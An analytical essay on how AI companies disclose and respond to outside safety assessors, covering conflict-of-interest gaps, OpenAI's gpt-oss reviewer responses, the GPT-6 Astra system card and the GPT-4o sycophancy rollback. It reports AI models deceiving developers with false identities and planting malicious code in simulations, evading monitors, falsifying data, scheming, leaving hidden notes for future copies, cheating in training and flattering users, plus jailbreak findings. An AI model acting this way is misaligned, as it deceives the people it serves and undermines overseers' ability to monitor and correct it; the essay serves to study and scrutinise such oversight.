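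Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's treatment of conflicts of interest because its question about employment covers only people who currently work for the company. An evaluator who left the company a month earlier, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

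He gives examples from recent assessments. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, and METR still answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently volunteered the information that the checklist missed. In another case, a former OpenAI employee contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job there.

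Bak-Coleman also argues that the rule against assessors controlled by the company under test should cover assessors controlled by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations apply a stricter rule to the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations.

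A few more questions on the checklist would easily close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address, because an assessor may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, even if nobody has offered or asked for anything. That can't be identified by asking about past employment. Funding independent of the company would reduce the financial pressure, but the company would still decide who gets access.

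### What authors disclose about themselves

Researchers who publish in journals usually have to declare their ties to industry. Medical journals have detailed rules, many based on a roughly one-page policy from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In recent years NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has asked authors to declare funding and competing interests in the final version of a paper.

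Philosophy, the field of many people who write about AI ethics, has much weaker rules. In 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, two philosophers at the University of California, wrote an open letter asking the field's journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), they write that AI companies now support philosophers through labs, fellowships and consulting, while disclosure norms are "basically non-existent". UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as saying that connections with industry have grown greatly in the last five years. The letter had about 170 signatories in July, and *The Journal of Philosophy* said it would consider the proposal before reopening submissions.

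Even philosophers with industry ties largely accepted the principle of disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to it but asked whether journals might later refuse to review industry-funded papers. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were advocating transparency, not a break with industry, though he thought a break was justified in special cases such as tobacco. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden, since academics may not know who paid for every conference trip. O'Connor answered that inconvenience was not a good reason to leave possible industry influence hidden.

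Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, agreed that journals should require disclosure but thought the letter went too far in calling for disclosure of close personal relationships with company employees and for retroactive disclosures from authors who had submitted their work under different rules. He also thought a failure to disclose might deserve a correction rather than a retraction. He was more worried that critics of AI would use the information to shun researchers with industry money, in a field he considers already heavily biased against the technology.

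Kumar's objection to retroactive disclosure seems like a fair reason not to punish authors, who could not have followed a rule that did not exist. But readers may still rely on the older papers, so it is a less persuasive reason to keep the information from them. A journal could invite authors to add a note without treating failure to do so as misconduct.

None of these rules would help much if a researcher's contract prevents her from describing what the company did. In the online discussion of the letter, one commenter asked how journals should handle researchers who sign non-disclosure agreements with companies, but nobody replied. A journal could ask authors whether a company had the right to approve the paper and whether it required any deletions. METR answered both questions in its notes on gpt-oss, but an author whose contract terms are confidential might need the company's permission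 to answer them.

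## What does a published answer to outside recommendations look like?

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it also published an unusually detailed answer to outsiders who had reviewed one of its safety tests. An appendix to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the recommendations OpenAI adopted and three that it rejected, with its reasons. This comes close to a response list, in which a company publishes the outside recommendations it received and says whether it adopted each one and why. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account, so readers can compare the two.

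### What the reviewers checked

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars' worth of computing could make it, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Its staff trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to become as good as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

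An experiment like this can easily make a model look safer than it is. The staff might train the model poorly, or their tests might miss the skills an attacker needs. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look for such weaknesses and recommend improvements. It chose a methodology review because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise to repeat the experiment.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a co-author of research on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of its training data and methods, and an hour to question the authors. According to METR, the reviewers also saw transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which the company had already retrained in this way. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b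 in light of the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence the test.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its reviews and evaluations, but that OpenAI and other companies have given it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI does not say in its accounts of this review whether SecureBio or Kang accepted payment.

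OpenAI also set rules on what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, and it had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules also allowed recommendations about safeguards.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the attacker in the experiment. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the retrained model, which others could develop further.

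The 14-day limit had a practical purpose, since a company preparing a launch can't use advice that takes six months to carry out. But it also meant the reviewers could only ask OpenAI to fix weaknesses it could address within the launch schedule. For example, a study of whether the model helps novices do better in a real laboratory would almost certainly have taken too long.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

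The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on nine of the urgent ones and two of the other ten. In the model card, it gives reasons for refusing the three urgent ones. It doesn't describe the other eight it turned down or explain why it did so, so readers can't tell whether they were trivial.

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI wrote of the reviewers' recommendations that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt," and METR says the reviewers received those reasons. The reviewers may therefore know why OpenAI rejected each of the 11 recommendations it did not adopt, but the public has reasons for only three.

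One of the METR recommendations OpenAI adopted was to train gpt-oss-120b on material more like ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The purpose was to see whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's expert benchmark on the test. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on OpenAI's three other biology tests. A model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA might have counted as High.

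OpenAI took laboratory procedures from the internet, used o3 to insert errors, and trained the model to find them. It also created a test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These were not available online, so the model could not have learned the answers from published sources. The retrained model still fell short of the experts on both tests.

In the paper, Wallace and colleagues give another reason for the extra training. Their early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in procedures. They don't mention METR's recommendation there, although they thank all three reviewers at the end. Both explanations could be true, but someone who read only the paper would probably think the idea came from OpenAI's staff. The model card and METR's account reveal the outside contribution.

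METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish between questions the model refused to answer and questions it could not answer. Both normally score zero, but an attacker can train away a refusal much more easily than a lack of knowledge. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, which could have led readers to badly underestimate its abilities. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and improved its biology skills, it scored higher than the company's estimate for an expert.

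The three refusals that OpenAI explained are harder to judge. A reviewer wanted OpenAI, in all its tests, to let the model make several attempts at each step and use the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this in other experiments and expected little benefit from repeating everything. The paper gives some support for that expectation, since none of the extra methods staff tried in the hacking tests improved the score by more than four percentage points.

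OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High. The reviewer argued that the test was an imperfect measure of how well a model could solve real laboratory problems. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations, but said that it provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would have left a major gap. It added that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

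This refusal may have mattered most of the three. ProtocolQA was much of the evidence that OpenAI's models were still behind experts in biology, so without it gpt-oss-120b might have been closer to counting as High. The new laboratory test also showed experts ahead, so dropping ProtocolQA is less likely to have changed the result. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, because OpenAI has not published the scores a model would need to count as High.

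The last reviewer suggestion that OpenAI declined was to calculate how well attackers could do by combining two models. An attacker could use a stronger closed model for most of a task and gpt-oss-120b only for the steps the closed model refused. OpenAI answered that the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks, because most of its tests replace dangerous questions with harmless ones, which closed models rarely refuse. That is a good reason not to do the calculation, but the risk from combining models remains unmeasured.

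### Where the two accounts differ

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as incorporated, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR and OpenAI probably disagree about one recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for the High level.

OpenAI lists this request as implemented, saying that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and explicitly kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR calls the request partially addressed. OpenAI had published how well experts did on its tests, but not which of those scores a model had to beat. It had explained only that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers safeguards and the ways an attacker might cause harm.

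When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, meaning that it had fixed the required results in advance. Pre-registration prevents a company from moving the threshold after seeing a model's score. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check any of this. METR suggested that companies could show their current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

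METR's label seems more accurate. OpenAI changed the text, but readers still can't tell from the paper what result would have qualified gpt-oss-120b as High.

The parties agree on most of the other urgent items. METR checked the published paper and concluded that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations. Its table also breaks down all 17 by type:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, according to METR |
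|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI was apparently more willing or able to improve its existing experiments than to add new tests. The short deadline may explain some of the difference. METR describes only its six urgent recommendations in detail, so its account does not cover the eight that OpenAI omitted.

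Some of the published numbers don't match. If METR marked six recommendations as urgent, the other reviewers must have marked the remaining six urgent ones, but they appear to have made only five recommendations in total. OpenAI also says it acted on 11 recommendations, but its appendix has ten entries for adopted recommendations. OpenAI may have combined overlapping recommendations, or the parties may have counted urgency differently. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by numbering the recommendations and naming the reviewer who made each one.

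### What the list reveals about the release

The list is good evidence that outside advice changed OpenAI's tests and how it reported them, but much weaker evidence that the advice affected the decision to release the model. Neither OpenAI nor METR described any recommendation to delay or cancel the launch, and the rules gave reviewers little opportunity to make one.

Advice about a test can still affect a release indirectly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received METR's recommendations, reviewed the testing and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model," but they did not try to make a final judgement about its risk. OpenAI might have decided differently if the model had reached that threshold on a better test. The list doesn't include scores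 from before and after each change, so outsiders can't see whether any recommendation moved the model's results closer to the threshold.

The release does not show that OpenAI ignored its reviewers. If a company improves a test as reviewers suggest and the result is still reassuring, it may be right to release the model. But the same list would also be consistent with a company that had already decided to release the model and accepted only advice that could not delay or block it.

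The list also leaves out an important part of OpenAI's case for release, the comparison with other developers' open-weight models. SecureBio, which reviewed OpenAI's method and ran its own tests, found that the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open-weight model then available for comparison. Other developers later released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b on tests relevant to biological risk. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in this area.

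Readers can't tell from the model card what OpenAI would have done if its competitors had released those models a month later. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned developers against looking only at how much risk a model adds to what is already available, because a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any single large step. METR did not assess the merits of releasing gpt-oss-120b, including whether this concern should have counted against it.

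OpenAI says it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its method. It does not say in the card whether the reviewers endorsed the conclusion that the model was below High, though some readers may infer that they did. METR says it did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's abilities.

### Reviews since gpt-oss

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests themselves, but it did not promise to publish a list of its responses each time. OpenAI or another company may have published a comparable list since, but several later reviews by METR seem to have produced other kinds of records.

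METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR had received two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the later one. METR also published an appendix on the differences between its own two reviews. Readers could compare the versions of Anthropic's report to see what had changed, but this would not show which changes METR had caused or what advice Anthropic had rejected.

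Two months later, METR (2026) published criticisms of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could address the missing response in one line, by correcting the number or explaining why it stood by it. The objection to the survey would need a longer answer, because Anthropic would have to show why its conclusion held without the survey or find better evidence.

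Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than companies had allowed in earlier evaluations.

Anthropic's reply to a later METR report was more general than OpenAI's appendix. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, along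 with new safety and security measures, but did not say whether it would answer METR's findings one by one.

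## What do companies' release documents say about outside findings?

Companies usually name some of the outsiders who tested a model and report some of their findings, but much less often describe how they responded. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from five named organisations but doesn't link any result to a particular change in the model or its safeguards. One of the clearest accounts of a company responding to outside advice is older and concerns an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

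### A four-step scale

Readers can check a company's account of an outside test against four questions:

1. Does the company name the assessor?
2. Does it report what the assessor found?
3. Does it say what it changed because of the finding?
4. Does it give reasons for what it did not change?

A company that answers only the first two questions has disclosed findings, but to disclose how it used them, it also has to say what it changed or why it didn't change anything. A company can answer a later question without answering an earlier one, for example by describing a change without naming the person who suggested it. OpenAI's list of responses for gpt-oss does well on all four questions, at least for the urgent recommendations.

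A low rating shows only what the company left out of a document. The company may have acted on a finding without saying so, and a reassuring finding may not need a response.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) alongside the model on 3 September. The table applies the scale to the main outside work in the card. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

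| Outside work | Assessor named | Finding reported | Change stated | Reasons for no change | Passage behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, on hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, with no response described |
| UK AISI, on attacks outside the assigned task | Yes | Yes | No | No | Such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, with no response described |
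| Apollo Research, on deception and sabotage | Yes | Yes | No | No | Apollo's warning that its results are weak evidence, with no direct reply |
| UK AISI, on the ability to evade monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | OpenAI's own alignment tests make it "confident in still deploying this model" |
| SecureBio, on biological abilities and safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | No | Safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused |
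| Irregular, on hacking | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | OpenAI lists the tests among its evidence for the "Critical" rating |
| Four private firms, on jailbreaks | No | Yes | No | No | No jailbreak met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| Workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders | No | No | Partly | No | It "helped expand our list of safeguards we are considering" |

UK AISI's test of attacks outside the assigned task produced the most worrying result. Its staff gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source software projects. It invented false identities to deceive their developers, made useful contributions to win their trust, and wrote malicious code for the projects. These attacks happened in about 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2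 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled it out.

No real project was at risk, because other AI models simulated every response. Astra often suspected this, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much the suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it retrained the model after this result, relied on another safeguard to stop such attacks, or considered them unlikely outside a simulation. Elsewhere in the card, it describes a new system that monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour, which might catch an attack of this kind. But it credits the idea to its experience using Astra internally.

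OpenAI also gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on this test. UK AISI published its own results on 28 September, and according to The Next Web, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and its set-up may have differed in other ways from the one used for the card's figures. Still, Astra did considerably worse than Sol on this test, although one of OpenAI's main claims about the launch was that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

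### A reason for going ahead

OpenAI comes closest to explaining a decision in its discussion of monitoring. Astra normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI uses another model to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems than Sol without writing down any reasoning. The length of problem solved half the time rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

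Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, but OpenAI's own tests showed that it could sometimes evade them when told to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its alignment tests, which showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

This is a real reason, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it beside such unwelcome results. But it depends on the alignment tests, and two outside assessors had given grounds for caution about those. UK AISI did so with its simulated attacks on open-source projects. The other assessor, Apollo Research, had three days to look for deception and sabotage, and saw little of either. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, about half of Astra's samples at its highest reasoning setting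 included a mention that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show, but it doesn't explain why those results still outweighed the loss of monitorability.

UK AISI also reported a fault that OpenAI could probably fix. Customers normally see a summary of the model's reasoning, but in long hacking simulations up to 80% of these summaries were missing. UK AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring by anyone who relied on them, including UK AISI. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem by launch, though one sentence would have been enough. The fault mattered more to outsiders than to OpenAI, because the company's own monitor reads the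 full reasoning.

### Where outside work may have counted

Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. OpenAI includes these tests in its evidence for rating Astra "Critical" in hacking. The rating brought stricter safeguards, so Irregular's work may have contributed to the decision to adopt them.

It is hard to tell how much Irregular's findings affected the Critical rating, because the rating is about hardened targets and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into the current release of a browser and a hardened operating system. The company doesn't discuss the difference between the two sets of results, but it evidently gave more weight to its own experts' more alarming evidence.

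The four firms that searched for jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model lost. The firms may have found lesser weaknesses. OpenAI says it tracks findings and repairs during testing, but gives no examples. It gives slightly more detail about its own automated searches, which found new jailbreaks that helped users develop exploits. It says it "implemented mitigations" for these.

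OpenAI is even vaguer about what its biology advisers recommended. It held a two-day workshop to prepare for models that could help experts create new biological threats, and says the discussion improved its choice of tests and its list of possible safeguards. It also surveyed 14 outside experts when it set provisional danger thresholds for three new biology tests. Readers can see the thresholds but not what the experts proposed, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's thresholds are stricter or looser than the experts wanted.

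METR's request for clear "High" criteria, made in the gpt-oss review, may also have had an effect. The Astra card gives a provisional threshold for each of the four tests OpenAI uses for that level in biology. A model has to score 54% on ProtocolQA, for example, to match a strong human expert. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI still doesn't say how many thresholds a model must pass to be treated as High. It also doesn't mention METR's request, so it may have published the thresholds for other reasons.

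Most people will not read a document this long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the card for a general audience, mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no outside assessor. Someone who read only this version would learn that Astra was better aligned than Sol but would not learn about the attacks in UK AISI's simulation.

OpenAI can add to a card after launch, and it revised this one several times in September. In one change log entry, it noted that a misconfigured test had produced incorrect health scores. It could use the same log to record what it later did about an assessor's finding.

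### Other recent releases

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5.5, an earlier model. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different forbidden requests, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so OpenAI's statement is much less useful than it would be if UK AISI had checked the fix.

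An Anthropic card from February 2026 has separate sections for UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs, covering about four pages in all. This makes the outside work easy to find, but the results can still be limited. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, Anthropic reported that Apollo gave no formal assessment because it had seen so many signs that the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic released the model. Apollo had not advised against release, and inconclusive tests give a company little to respond to.

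Google named UK AISI, Apollo and two security firms as outside testers when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. A year later, it highlighted the US government's pre-release testing of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google offered the model first to people who defend computer systems, with wider access to follow. The article doesn't link this restriction to the government's findings, so Google may have acted on them or may have planned the restriction from the start.

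Companies now release models so quickly that a card can go out of date within weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, a day after OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments, so findings from those assessments can't have informed its release.

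### Documents that link advice to a response

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo, an outside tester, had advised against releasing an early version of the model, either inside the company or to the public. Apollo gave this advice because of how often that version schemed and deceived when deception would help it. The early version had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

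Anthropic named Apollo, reported the advice and gave its own response. It said its staff had seen similar problems in the early version, which was far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that it had largely fixed this in training before release. Anthropic therefore answered the first three questions on the scale.

The case is weaker evidence that Apollo changed the release. Anthropic's staff had found the same problem, so the company might have fixed it without Apollo. Developers also rarely intend to sell an early version. The assurance that the final model was safe enough appears to have been based mainly on Anthropic's own tests. Even so, the release documents show what Apollo recommended and how Anthropic responded, which is more than the Astra card includes for any named assessor.

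METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more detailed, but most of the available information about them comes from METR. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, together with METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. The report mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, so the review could influence later reports and models but not that release.

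For the later reviews, such as the one on Claude Opus 4.6, readers can't tell which edits Anthropic made because of METR. Anthropic has been more willing to publish METR's criticisms, or let METR publish them, than to answer each one.

OpenAI was more systematic when it asked the public for advice. In August 2025 it published the results of an exercise in which about 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It turned the differences into proposed changes and said which it had adopted and which it had not. For example, it declined to loosen its limits on political content tailored to particular audiences because it was worried about large-scale political targeting.

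This exercise comes close to a response list. OpenAI later mentioned its "collective alignment projects" among the ways outsiders contribute to its safety work. But the participants were members of the public giving opinions. A company can also accept a change of wording more easily than a finding that it should delay a launch, and a new sentence in the Model Spec doesn't prove that a released model follows it.

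OpenAI collected views from about 1,000 people, reduced them to a manageable number of proposals and explained its answers. This weakens one possible excuse for not responding to outside assessors, that it would be too difficult. Only a handful of assessors test a new model, so answering them should be easier, although some details would have to stay confidential.

### Funded research that companies say they use

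Of the fellows' research, a training method called inoculation prompting is the most likely to have reached a product. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also misbehave in other ways. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model may still cheat on them, but it is less likely to learn to misbehave without permission.

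Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme were among those who developed inoculation prompting in 2025. That November, in research on cheating during training, Anthropic wrote that it had begun to use the technique when training Claude. This is more specific than a statement that research "can inform" safety work, because Anthropic named a technique that it uses on its main product.

In its statement, Anthropic did not say which Claude models it had trained this way, how much the method improved them, or whether it adopted the method because of the fellows' paper. Its own employees also worked on the method, and another group published a similar idea at about the same time. The fellows probably helped, but the statement doesn't show that Claude would have been trained differently without them.

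Tests are easier to trace than training methods, because a company normally names a test when it reports the score. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automatically searches models for bad behaviour. Several of its authors appear to have been Anthropic fellows. Anthropic's February 2026 card included a section of comparisons made with Petri. UK AISI then ran the simulated attacks on Astra, a competitor's model, with its own version of Petri, which helped to expose a weakness in the model.

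Outside work can become part of a company's decision rule, as SecureBio's virology questions did at OpenAI. SecureBio gave a set of difficult laboratory questions to 36 virologists, who answered 22% correctly on average. According to the Astra card, OpenAI used the virologists' results to set a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of the others. Astra scored about 56%, one of the three results above the threshold that led OpenAI to treat the model as High in biology and keep the matching safeguards.

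In this example, a reader can trace an outside group's research from the original study to a number, and from that number to a decision. The example doesn't prove that a grant changed a release, because OpenAI doesn't say that it funded the questions, and other evidence supported the same decision.

### What the transparency surveys score

Several groups compare what AI companies disclose, but none of the main surveys appears to score whether a company says what it did with a particular outside finding.

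Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored twelve safety frameworks and published a quotation and reasons for each of their 780 scores. Companies did poorly on independent oversight. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

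The scores are based on written promises, so a company could promise to consult outsiders, score well and then ignore them. The study also found that some companies weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. The researchers note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and reasons. Outsiders have the same difficulty when a safeguard appears in a system card, or disappears from it, without explanation.

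The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies earn points for publishing information about their tests and safeguards, but no indicator appears to cover whether they responded to their outside assessors.

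The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies credit for outside testing before release and for independent review of their own tests. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. The grades cover safety practice as a whole, so a company could improve its grade without explaining what it did with an assessor's advice.

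The Future of Life Institute separately compared the companies' 2025 commitments with the European Union's code of practice for AI. It found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and no mention of internal or external audits in the frameworks of Meta and xAI. Anthropic had promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The comparison covers who decides, who advises and what companies promise to publish, but has no separate entry for how they respond to outside findings.

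Narrower studies look at how companies describe their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed model reports from that spring, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked what each report included or left out about the company's methods for testing chemical and biological risks. A company could describe those methods fully without saying what it did when an outsider found a fault in them.

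## What have incidents and press reports shown about outside advice and product decisions?

Incidents and leaks have shown that OpenAI went ahead with products despite doubts among its own testers and advisers, but they can't show how often AI companies do this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some testers had found slightly off. In January 2026, according to press reports, its panel of well-being experts objected unanimously to a feature the company still planned to launch. The testers' doubts became public because the update failed, and the panel's objection because people familiar with the matter talked to a newspaper.

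Incidents and press reports give a skewed sample of how companies treat outside advice. Advice that a company followed rarely makes news, because the harm never happened. Ignored advice that turned out to be mistaken rarely does either. For example, two companies might each receive 100 warnings over several years, with one acting on 90 of them and the other on ten. If two ignored warnings at each company led to visible trouble, the press would have two stories about each, and readers couldn't tell which company was more careful.

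A single case can still show how a company weighed advice against other evidence and what it considered a good enough reason to go ahead. Companies seldom publish that much detail about a launch that went well.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and other early signs that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

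The fullest account of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

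The testers worked at OpenAI, which calls them "internal experts" and describes them as experienced model designers who spend time with each new model before launch. OpenAI doesn't mention any outside testers for this update. At the time, it used them for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and a personality update to a model almost a year old may not have counted as either.

The case is therefore only indirect evidence about outside advice. But these testers knew the model well and had a regular place in the launch process. If they couldn't stop the update, an outsider with the same worry would probably have had even less effect.

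The testers' warning was also vague. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Experienced testers may find something slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, so it is hard to judge whether the decision to launch was careless or a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The lack of a specific test for sycophancy before launch is easier to criticise, because OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

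User approval was especially weak evidence in this case because it had probably helped cause the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. People often like an agreeable chatbot, and a model trained to win their approval would probably also do well in a trial that measured it.

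OpenAI employees offered other explanations on social media, some of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's official account blames the training and mentions the system message only as part of the fix. Both explanations could be true, but someone who read only the official account would miss one of them.

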